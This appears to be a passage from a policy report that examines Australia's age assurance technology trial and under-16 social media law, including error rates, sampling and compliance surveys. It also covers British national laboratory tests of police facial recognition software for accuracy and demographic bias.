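In the text about the age limit of 16, ACCS reported that 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds were refused despite being eligible, but the table on the next page gives 13.9% and 8.66%. The text also places the 95% pass rate at age 19 and above, but in the table 18-year-olds exceed 95% and 19-year-olds fall short of it.

The team most likely revised the data without updating all the text. Part D contains other signs of this. One graphic shows 28,514 facial image tests, but its written description gives 27,457. Part D also gives two versions of the sample sizes for skin tone. These look like mistakes made in a hurry and don't suggest an attempt to mislead.

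More importantly, in the same passage ACCS discussed the eligible users whom the software wrongly refused but not the under-age users it wrongly admitted. A reader who skipped the table would learn that the software refused 8.5% of 16-year-olds, but not that it passed 73% of 15-year-olds.

The report on Rigr AI has a similar problem. In their closing observations, the evaluators wrote that the software had true positive rates "consistently above 94% from age 13 upwards" for age limits of 13 and 16. A true positive rate is the share of eligible people who pass. In the report's own tables, the rate was 44.58% for 13-year-olds with a limit of 13 and 24.18% for 16-year-olds with a limit of 16. The Part D profile of Yoti contains the identical sentence, so someone probably copied it from one report into the other. The team checked the report and the provider reviewed it, but the mistake remained.

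ACCS also wrote in Part D that independent evaluation had "generally substantiated" providers' claims about performance. But in its profile of one provider, IDMission, ACCS credited the software with an average error of under one year, then reported an average error above 4.5 years in laboratory and school tests, where the software let many under-age users through. Elsewhere, ACCS used Yoti's own published figures to show that accuracy had improved since 2019 and called them "verified", without saying who had verified them.

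### Skin tone and First Nations users

The main report's headline finding is that systems performed "broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous populations". In Part D, ACCS found no statistically significant evidence that the software worked worse for First Nations users, but called the samples for such groups inadequate. A small sample can easily miss a real difference, so this result only weakly supports the headline finding.

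For skin tone, ACCS sorted the photographs into three groups and compared the software's average error in years:

- 2.55 years for the lightest group
- 2.60 years for the middle group
- 3.01 years for the darkest group

ACCS then divided each figure by the average of the three, 2.72. The ratio for the group with the darkest skin was 1.11, which ACCS considered acceptable because it lay between 0.80 and 1.25. That range comes from the four-fifths rule, an American test for discrimination in hiring. ACCS used this range because it found the 1% limit in the relevant technical standard too ambiguous to apply.

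The choice of measure makes a finding of consistency more likely. The four-fifths rule was designed to compare success rates between groups, such as the share of applicants from each group who get a job. The equivalent here would be how often the software wrongly admits or refuses people in each group. ACCS recommended examining these error rates in future work, and elsewhere in Part D it noted more false positives among users with darker skin.

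The Free Speech Union of Australia, which has campaigned against the age rules, made such a comparison with the published data. It selected 220 results for First Nations people in the two darkest of the six skin types and found that the software had passed 59.5% of those under 16 as 16 or over. The equivalent figure for everyone under 16 in ACCS's main table is about 43%. The figures cover different sets of providers and may cover different mixes of ages, but the gap is large enough that ACCS should have investigated it before publishing a reassuring headline.

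### How many participants the trial needed

ACCS calculated that the trial needed at least 1,067 participants for a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and 384 within a smaller group for a margin of 5 points. The methodology volume gives the formula as n = Z²/E², where n is the number of participants, Z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level and E is the margin of error.

ACCS printed the wrong formula for those numbers. For a 3% margin, 1.96² divided by 0.03² is about 4,268, four times the stated figure. The correct formula for estimating a proportion is n = Z² × p(1 − p)/E², where p is the true proportion, such as the share of 15-year-olds who pass. Nobody knows p in advance, so statisticians usually assume 0.5, which gives the largest sample. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 and n is 1,067, the figure ACCS stated.

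A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a simple random sample, in which every person is chosen separately, but the trial recruited pupils in groups from 11 schools. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar backgrounds, and they probably took the test in the same rooms, with the same lighting and similar devices. If bad lighting caused an error for one pupil, it probably did so for the next. Each extra pupil from the same school therefore adds less information than a pupil from a different school.

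Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of people in each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). With about 1,275 participants in 11 schools, m is about 116. If ρ were only 0.02, an assumed value, the design effect would be 3.3, and the participants would give about as much precision as 386 people chosen at random, which is barely enough for the 5% margin.

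Even a sample of 1,067 independent participants would only support an estimate for the whole group. The policy questions are about how a particular product performs at a particular age, and those samples were much smaller. In the school tests, Rigr AI's software wrongly passed 5 of 53 participants aged 15, or 9.4%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 21%, before allowing for clustering.

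### What ACCS published, and on what terms

ACCS published a ten-volume report on the Age Assurance Technology Trial. It also put minutes of advisory board meetings, a risk register, the evaluation proposal and two datasets on the trial's website. The Department of Infrastructure also published the report and refers readers to the trial's website for the data.

The main dataset contains individual results, so outsiders could recalculate the error rates, but it has gaps. According to the Free Speech Union, letters replace the providers' names, though the group worked out which letters stood for Yoti and Privately. The dataset records skin tone only for the stored photographs. The mystery shopper data does not show which product each person was rating. ACCS wrote that a public research archive, the Open Science Framework, also holds the test reports, data tables and anonymised test logs.

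This openness let outsiders scrutinize the trial. When the Guardian used the data to question the finding on bias, Allen welcomed the analysis and said the data had been published partly to encourage such work, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Most of the criticisms of the error rates above rely on figures that ACCS chose to release.

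The publication rule for individual test reports was much less satisfactory, because in effect it let each provider block the report on its own product. Providers could correct drafts and add comments, but ACCS published a final report only after the provider had "confirmed agreement" with the findings and with how the report represented the product.

There is no public evidence that a company did so. Rigr AI's published report included very high refusal rates, so the rule did not keep all bad results from the public. The Free Speech Union found no individual report for one of the six most mature systems, but the reason is unknown. The rule could still have influenced the reports, because evaluators who need a company's agreement to publish have a reason to soften their wording. ACCS could have avoided the problem by giving providers a fixed period to comment and then publishing the report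 whether or not they agreed.

### The American public test

In the United States, a federal laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests the same kind of software. Developers voluntarily submit algorithms to its Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. The programme's first age estimation results, published in May 2024, covered six algorithms and about 11.5 million photographs from US government collections, such as visa applications and police mugshots.

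NIST names the developers and publishes their results, including the weak ones. It runs every algorithm on the same photographs, so buyers can compare products. On one set of visa photographs, the average error fell from 4.3 years in NIST's previous test in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. NIST found no single best algorithm, and error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. It adds results as developers submit new versions, so the 2024 figures are a baseline rather than a current ranking.

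The American test is narrower than the Australian one. It is a technology evaluation on stored official photographs, so a government would still need something like the school and mystery shopper tests to learn how a whole product performs. But most of the Australian trial's data came from running stored photographs through software, which a public laboratory already does on a far larger scale.

Companies use both kinds of test. Yoti publicised its NIST results in 2024 and planned to request a further test on children aged 6 to 17 once ACCS had suitable photographs collected with consent, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Such photographs are hard to obtain because parents have to agree to their use. A certification firm with a good collection has something that providers need and a government would take time to build.

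## From the Australian trial to the under-16 social media rules

Australia's Parliament set a minimum age for social media before ACCS had tested any products. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, and at first set a maximum fine of A$49.5 million for failing to do so. The trial's error rates came too late to affect the age limit, but they could still affect what the regulator asked platforms to do.

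### Which decisions were still open

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | The government announces the trial |
| November 2024 | ACCS wins the contract; Parliament passes the minimum age law |
| January 2025 | Companies volunteer their products for testing |
| June 2025 | The trial team releases its preliminary findings |
| 31 August 2025 | The government publishes the final report |
| 16 September 2025 | eSafety issues its guidance on reasonable steps |
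| 10 December 2025 | The duty on platforms takes effect |

*Under-16 social media ban*, a summary by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, dates the law to December 2024, when the bill received royal assent. By then Parliament had set the age limit and required the platforms' duty to start within a year. The Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* explains that the law puts the whole burden on platforms, with no penalties for children or parents.

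Two other choices in the law limited what the trial could contribute. Platforms may not rely solely on government-issued identity documents, although ACCS found these among the most effective checks, according to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*. The law also makes no exception for children whose parents consent, so most of the options described in ACCS's volumes on parental control and parental consent could not help an under-16 keep an account.

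The minister could still exempt some kinds of service. On 12 June 2025 Wells asked eSafety for advice on exemptions and received it a week later, according to the Department of Infrastructure. eSafety recommended focusing on harmful and deceptive design features, which the trial did not cover.

The trial had more influence on the meaning of "reasonable steps". The regulator, eSafety, issued its guidance 16 days after the government published the trial's final report, but it had already commented on a draft of the preliminary report. Platforms then had 85 days to comply.

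### What the minister said the report showed

When the government published the report, Communications Minister Anika Wells announced that the trial had found age assurance "effective in protecting young Australians" from explicit and age-inappropriate content. ACCS had examined how well products establish a person's age, which is only one of the things that determine whether a child sees less pornography or leaves social media. It had not measured whether the products protected children. Wells also said the trial showed that platforms could safeguard users' privacy, a finding that rested largely on what providers had told the evaluators.

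The Age Check Certification Scheme had been more careful, writing in its preamble that the report was neutral on policy, did not relate to a specific regulatory regime and could not be used to check compliance with Australian law. It had also found no product guaranteed to work in every deployment. Wells acknowledged that no single solution suits every case and described the report as one part of a broad evidence base. But when eSafety issued its guidance two weeks later, she told platforms there was "no excuse for non-compliance".

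ACCS's own headlines encouraged this stronger reading. In one, ACCS said that no substantial technological limitations prevented the use of age assurance "to meet policy goals". That claim is hard to reconcile with a report that relates to no particular regime, because whether an error rate is a substantial limitation depends on the goal. *New Report Tests Digital Age Checks in Australia*, by another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, called the trial "clearly more than a technical feasibility test" because the government was likely to base regulation on it.

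### What eSafety took into its guidance

eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* lists the trial's final report among the guidance's sources, along with public consultation and talks with industry. The clearest borrowing is the idea of layered checks. ACCS used "successive validation" to mean a series of checks in which later methods make up for the weaknesses of the first. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report on compliance, similarly describes the guidance as a "waterfall" of checks that builds confidence in a user's age. If a platform has reason to doubt the age of someone who passed a facial estimate, it should require a more robust check, such as one through a bank or an identity document.

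eSafety also kept the reasoning behind a buffer. In the progress report, it cited the trial for the finding that facial age estimation works best for people considerably older or younger than the limit and makes more errors near 16. But it did not repeat ACCS's recommendation of a margin of two or three years. That leaves a lot of room, since a three-year margin could roughly halve the share of 15-year-olds who pass.

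*Identifying under 16s for social media management the Australian way*, published by the American think tank AEI, notes that the guidance sets no minimum accuracy and requires no particular method. There are reasons not to set a minimum, since platforms could treat a fixed figure as a target and stop improving once they met it, and ACCS had warned against comparing accuracy across different methods. But ACCS had left the acceptable error rate to policymakers, and eSafety then left it to platforms, subject to a review of all their steps together. eSafety wrote that what is reasonable is ultimately a question for the courts, so a judge may be the first person to decide how many 15-year-olds a platform can wrongly admit.

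The industry did not get the legal protection it wanted for certified products. In June 2025 Iain Corby, the trade association's director, told Biometric Update that using a certified age assurance product should be "sufficient defence to lawsuits and enforcement action". eSafety's approach is nearly the opposite, because no single product satisfies the duty. The progress report's summary of what eSafety expects from platforms does not mention certificates. eSafety still depended on the industry for technical advice. When it criticised platforms for allowing ten or more attempts at the same check, it used the limit of five that age assurance providers recommend.

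The trial exposed a problem with data retention. ACCS found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age check, apparently because they expected to be asked for them. But the law requires companies to destroy personal information once they no longer need it to keep under-16s off a platform. Squire Patton Boggs asked whether a platform that had refused a 14-year-old could keep the child's data in case the child tried again, and found no answer in the law.

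eSafety's guidance requires platforms to keep records, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner adopted social media minimum age regulatory guidance*. eSafety assesses systems and processes rather than individual accounts, so those records should not need to include anyone's photograph.

### Accounts removed and children who stayed

In response to legally enforceable notices, platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. By early March 2026 they had blocked over 300,000 more. Many of these accounts were dormant or belonged to children who had several, and eSafety warned against using the figures to judge compliance. Meta has published its own first-year count of 1.5 million teenagers' accounts, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

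Surveys are more informative. eSafety first questioned 898 parents and carers in January and February 2026, then began reporting on a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and their parents. The Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes how the researchers weighted that study's answers to match the population. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) gives the number of children in the study's first follow-up.

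| Survey | Who answered | Children with an account before | Children with an account after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| March to April 2026 | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 52.4% | 42.1% |

Judging by the parents' answers, the share of children with accounts fell by more than a third, while the children's answers suggest a fall of a fifth. Some of the gap may come from the different ages and dates. But the children's answers are probably more reliable, especially since the study also found, as Internet Retailing noted, a rise in the share of parents who did not know their child was using social media.

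Use fell even less than account ownership, from 85.9% to 81.5%. That figure includes children who browse without logging in or use a relative's profile, neither of which the law forbids. A study in the *British Medical Journal* found that 85% of participants were still using restricted platforms. News reports differ on the participants' ages, which are 12 to 15 in South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) and 12 to 17 in ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

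eSafety enforces the law that it is evaluating, so it has an interest in blaming platforms for disappointing results. It also published findings that do not flatter the policy, such as little or no change in what children do offline. The study has no comparison group because the law applies to the whole country, and eSafety cautioned that three months of data cannot establish lasting effects or whether a given platform complied.

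There is little evidence that platforms have mistakenly refused people aged 16 or over. eSafety received some complaints about this but concluded that it did not appear to be widespread. Nobody seems to have surveyed 16- and 17-year-olds about it, and some of those refused may have passed a different check or given up instead of complaining. Platforms that rarely check ages will also make few mistakes of this kind.

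### Investigations and court cases

On 31 March 2026 eSafety announced that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It aimed to decide on enforcement in at least some of these cases by the middle of the year. To win a case, it must show that the platform lacked appropriate systems, not just that under-age users were present.

By June the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was saying that too many children remained on social media. The government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). The maximum is now A$109.2 million. In October Wells expected court action against all five platforms and said of the Commissioner, "She's now using those powers to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

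On 3 November 2026 the High Court also began hearing challenges to the law from Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. Both argue that the law restricts the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called it "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). These challenges are mainly about rights, so even if the government wins, courts would still have to decide in the enforcement cases what error rates are acceptable.

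### Whether the trial predicted these results

The most common failure was that platforms did not ask children to confirm their age, which was outside the trial's scope. Of the children who still had an account in March and April, 50.2% said that a platform had not asked them. ACCS tested what providers' products could do, but those products cannot stop children who are never asked to use them. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* argued that the results largely reflect social media companies' willingness to break the law, though a court has yet to decide whether they broke it. The survey does not refute ACCS's claim that age assurance "can be done", but it shows that the claim was little help to the government in predicting what platforms would do.

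The problem with facial age estimation was predictable from the trial's data. At least one platform invited users who had already declared that they were under 16 to take an age check if they had entered the wrong age. eSafety wrote that platforms offering facial estimates to self-declared 14- and 15-year-olds "would have been aware" that many would wrongly pass. ACCS's main table had already shown that the software passed most children of both ages.

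In the follow-up survey, 18.2% of children who still had accounts said that a check had estimated their age incorrectly. That number can't be compared with ACCS's error rates because it leaves out children who lost their accounts after a correct estimate, and because about half of those who answered had never faced a check on at least one platform.

Repeated attempts make even good software easier to get past, and ACCS's main tables do not show by how much because they count each test separately. If a product wrongly passed a 15-year-old in one attempt out of ten and every attempt were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, after five attempts and 65% after ten. The true increase would be smaller because the same face tends to produce similar estimates, but a child can change the lighting, the angle or the make-up between attempts. A platform that allows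 unlimited attempts can therefore wrongly pass a far larger share of children than the product does in a single attempt.

### Use of the trial abroad

The trade association began promoting the trial to other countries as soon as the preliminary findings appeared. Julie Dawson, one of its co-chairs, told Biometric Update that the final report could provide a "scalable blueprint for global markets", including Britain, Singapore and Europe. Dawson works for Yoti, whose software was in the trial. The other co-chair, Alastair Graham, said the trial had tested "a statistically representative sample of Australia's diverse population", but in the full report ACCS called its samples of some groups inadequate.

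Foreign governments have shown more interest in the law than in the trial. *Australia investigates tech giants over social media ban compliance* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, reports that policymakers around the world are studying the ban and that poor compliance could weaken support for similar measures elsewhere. A government that wants to copy the law can reuse some of ACCS's evidence on products, but would still need local tests, because populations and access to identity documents differ between countries. It would also need to know whether platforms will run the checks, and eSafety's surveys are better evidence of that than the trial.

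### Whether the trial justified a decision already made

Critics could argue from the timetable that the trial's purpose was to justify a policy the government had already chosen. Nobody set a pass mark in advance, so almost any result short of general failure would have supported the finding that age assurance can be done. The trial team announced that finding in June 2025, before outsiders could examine the data, and the minister used the final report to tell platforms that they had the tools they needed.

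However, the government announced the trial six months before Parliament voted, and the tender covered ages from 13 to 16 because the age limit was still undecided. Governments often choose a goal first and then look for the means. eSafety needed to know what kinds of product existed and what their weaknesses were, partly because what counts as "reasonable" depends on what is technically feasible. A platform will now find it harder to argue in court that no usable technology was available, and eSafety has already used the trial's warning about errors near 16 to criticise platforms.

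That is a good defence of the trial as a source for the guidance, but it doesn't justify passing the law first. Parliament could have waited seven months for the final report, which was due in June 2025, or made the start of the duty depend on published error rates. Even for the guidance, proof of feasibility wasn't enough, because eSafety also needed to know how many 15-year-olds pass when a platform uses a buffer and how many pass after several attempts. The department had the chance to ask for both figures, since it had to approve the evaluation plan before testing began in 2025, when the age limit was already law.

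## Police facial recognition in Britain: tests by a national laboratory

British police forces buy facial recognition software from private companies, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tests it. As a public body, NPL has much less to gain from the sector's growth than a certification firm such as ACCS, but its clients for these tests are the police and the Home Office (the interior ministry), which want to use the software.

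Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan a street, and the software alerts officers if a passer-by resembles a photograph on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer compares a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with a database of photographs taken in custody.

### Two error rates for the same street trials

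London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex academics, watched the last six from the control rooms and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). A research grant, not the police, paid for their work. They sent the force a draft and offered it a right of reply, which it declined.

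In those six trials the software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 of them as mistaken and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but failed to reach four. The software had misidentified 14 of the 22 people they stopped.

Only 8 of the 42 alerts (19%) were confirmed as correct, and news reports called the system 81% inaccurate. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the force attacked the findings and put its error rate at 0.1%. It had divided the false alerts by all the faces the cameras processed, nearly all of which triggered no alert.

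Both figures can describe the same system. In four of the Met's trials, the software on average recognised 72% of wanted people and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest. At those rates, if 10,000 people walk past the cameras and five of them are on the watchlist, it will produce about ten false alerts and three or four correct ones. The false alerts would affect 0.1% of passers-by but make up nearly three-quarters of all alerts.

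The Met's measure is how likely the software is to wrongly flag a passer-by. The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, but it depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, calculated that 90% of South Wales Police's alerts (2,825 of 3,140) had been false.

The evidence also did not fully support the 81% figure. Fussey and Murray had warned that nobody checked the identity of the 20 people whom officers did not stop, so some of those alerts may have been correct. Their finding about the officers was firmer. Officers had judged all 22 matches credible before making the stops, and Fussey and Murray concluded that human judgement of the alerts was "extremely unreliable".

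They also criticised the design of the trials. The force had concentrated on technical accuracy and had no clear plan for finding out whether the cameras helped police work. It also combined research with real policing, so an officer could see a person who avoided the cameras as suspicious when that person might only be declining to take part in an experiment.

### The 2023 test of NEC's software

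A Court of Appeal ruling in 2020 created legal pressure for a better test. The court found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The following year the Home Office gave the Met money for a test covering the two forces, both of which used software from the Japanese company NEC.

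NPL wrote the method, ran the analysis and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). The police supplied the server, the software licence, the custody photographs and some of the volunteers. NEC wrote a program to process large batches of photographs, following NPL's specification. The University of Kent and Ingenium Biometrics reviewed the work, though Ingenium had also helped to photograph the volunteers.

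The 405 volunteers were mostly extras from acting agencies, along with police cadets aged 12 to 18. In July and August 2022 they walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. The volunteers were not on the police watchlists, so they did not interrupt the operations. NPL later replayed the video against a list that included the volunteers to see how often the software recognised them, and against a list without them to count false alerts. Each measurement covered about 4,000 walks.

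The list without the volunteers held 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It was about 20 times larger than any watchlist the police had used. False alerts are rare, and a longer list gives the software more chances to make one. NPL then scaled the false alert rate down to a list of realistic length, assuming that the rate is proportional to length. A rate of 0.30% with 178,000 photographs becomes 0.017% with 10,000 (0.30% × 10,000/178,000), or about one false alert for every 6,000 people.

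The next table shows the results with the large list and one set of camera settings.

| Face-match threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alert rate | Asian volunteers wrongly flagged | Black volunteers wrongly flagged | White volunteers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
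| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

NPL reported a headline recognition rate of 89% at 0.60, NEC's default threshold. The rate was 85% before NPL relaxed the settings that decide which faces in the London video the software tries to match, a change that slightly increased false alerts. Tuning a product before reporting its score can make it look better than it is, but NPL published both results and explained the change.

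At the default threshold, the software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers. It did worst with Black women, at 83%, compared with 90% for everyone else. NPL classed that gap as not statistically significant because the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. A result so close to the cut-off is still a reason for further testing.

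Men and women triggered false alerts in about equal numbers. Differences by ethnicity became statistically significant at thresholds below 0.60. At 0.56, two-thirds of the volunteers wrongly flagged were Black, though Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. NPL concluded that the software was "equitable" at 0.60 and above and recommended that police use thresholds in that range where possible.

### How much a handful of false alerts can prove

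With the settings behind the headline figure, the finding about false alerts at 0.60 is based on only seven people, four Asian and three Black. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 0.55⁷, or 1.5%. This calculation overstates the evidence of a difference, because it tests a pattern noticed in the same data. Even so, seven people are far too few to show that the software treats groups equally, and the tendency that is clear at 0.56 probably persists at 0.60.

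NPL answers that equity depends on what happens in actual use. It counted a system as equitable if there was no difference between groups, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it was too small to matter in practice. With a watchlist of 10,000 and 30,000 passers-by, the software would produce about five false alerts a day, so even a very unequal distribution would affect few people. This is a good argument for using a high threshold, and it supports the claim that the software makes few mistakes, but it does not show that those mistakes fall equally across groups.

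Later results fit both points. In 2024–25 the Met used the 0.60 threshold, and only ten of its 2,077 alerts were false, according to POST, Parliament's research office. About 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, as Big Brother Watch noted in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025). If the two figures cover the same period, that is eight people out of ten. The share also depends on where the police put the cameras and who was on the watchlist, so it does not show how much the software contributed.

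The police's own summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), accurately stated that live facial recognition had settings without significant differences between groups. It was less careful in reporting "no demographic performance variation" for retrospective searches. NPL had found that the correct person always came top of the results, whatever their ethnicity, but most of the volunteers who had high-scoring wrong matches in the same searches were Black. The photographs were also unusually good, because the testers generally took another if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut.

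South Wales Police resumed using live facial recognition in 2023 after NPL published its findings. By the end of 2025, 13 forces were using it, some with software that NPL had not yet tested.

### What NPL found in the national database

All British forces can run retrospective searches on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned a test of the database's search software, which Cognitec supplies. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. The laboratory reused the 2022 photographs, with a database of about 180,000 images.

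In this test, a false positive occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one possible match. The people at risk are therefore those in the database, whom police may treat as potential suspects.

| Group searched for | False positives, threshold 0.9 | False positives, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
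| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Correct person found, all groups | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women. The wrong candidates mostly came from the same group as the person searched for. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 4%. When NPL reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, which include far more White men, those shares became 9% and 29%. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the software.

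The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, have refused to name the threshold the police use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software finds the correct person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting. In NPL's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office nevertheless said the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

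### Who knew about the Cognitec results, and when

Much of this history is public only because journalists obtained police documents. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the NPCC had raised the threshold to reduce the bias and then reversed its decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests of the upgraded software find more false positives for women and differences between racial groups |
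| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions NPL's test |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of NPL's findings, and the NPCC orders a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | The NPCC reverses the order after forces complain |
| October 2025 | NPL completes the published version of its report |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The forces complained that the higher threshold produced too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That is a much bigger fall than expected from NPL's test, where raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications only from 99% to 92%. Perhaps most of the lost leads were false, which would justify the higher threshold. Or real CCTV images may be so much worse than NPL's photographs that even correct matches score poorly, which would mean that the higher threshold stopped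 police from finding real suspects. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC has published the data needed to tell which explanation is right.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only around the time of publication, more than a year after police chiefs did. At the Home Office's stated rate of 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about 350,000 in the 14 months between the NPCC's reversal and publication. In Britain the customer controlled when the public saw the results, whereas the Australian trial in effect let each provider block the report on its own product.

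The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check every possible match, and that police always seek other evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The human checks are a reasonable safeguard, and officers at a desk have more time to make them than those in the Met's street trials. But NPL excluded human checks from all its tests, so it did not measure how many errors they catch. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue.

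### The replacement software

The Home Office chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia for its new national facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran it on the same photographs, using a script that Idemia supplied, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

Idemia's software did much better than Cognitec's. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (its scores use a different scale), it found every correct person and returned no false positives. Cognitec's software, when set to return no false positives in the same test, missed about 8% of correct matches. The two products can be compared directly because they were tested on the same photographs, as in NIST's American tests.

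Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though NPL did not find the variation by ethnicity and sex statistically significant. At 7,727, the software recognised 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a significant difference.

The Home Office wrote in its summary that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", which matches the evidence. Its spokesperson went further and told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". NPL had warned that poorer images may need a different threshold, so police cannot assume that the perfect range will hold for CCTV images. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026.

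### Corsight and the Essex pause

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024 with software from Corsight, an Israeli company. According to the force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026), its evidence on bias included studies that Corsight had provided during procurement. Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking Corsight's claims "at face value".

The force and national police bodies later commissioned two studies. For the first, University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a deployment. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. This bias differs from the Cognitec one because it makes a wanted White person more likely to walk past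 unnoticed. Essex paused its deployments, and the public learned of this from an ICO audit in March 2026.

For the second study, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) replayed its 2022 video through Corsight's software, with a watchlist of 180,000. Its report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), gives the following results.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts (people affected) | Black false alert rate | Asian false alert rate | White false alert rate |
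|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 (27) | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 (10) | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 (3) | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 2 (1) | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 55, which some deployments had used, NPL judged the software equitable but acknowledged that seven false alerts were too few to reveal differences between groups. The percentages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven. At 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, NPL judged the software not equitable because the expected false alert rate for Black women was 0.27%. National police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000, or 0.1%. By the same calculation, the rate at 55 is about 0.08%, which is just under the limit but too uncertain to be reassuring.

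NPL also found that the software recognised Black men more often than White men, by 94% to 86% at a threshold of 55. The Cambridge researchers had found a difference in the same direction, but they called theirs significant and NPL did not.

In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police said it had consulted the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, who advised against setting the match threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. Taylor also saw no case for a threshold above 55, because police would miss more offenders. The force chose 55. It also claimed that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, although NPL had found such evidence at thresholds of 50 and below. Corsight has since changed its software in response to the Cambridge findings.

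### Legislation

Fussey and Murray warned in 2019 that no law explicitly authorised the Met's trials and that a court might well find them unlawful. The Met still began operational use in 2020. There was still no dedicated law in January 2026, when the home secretary announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50.

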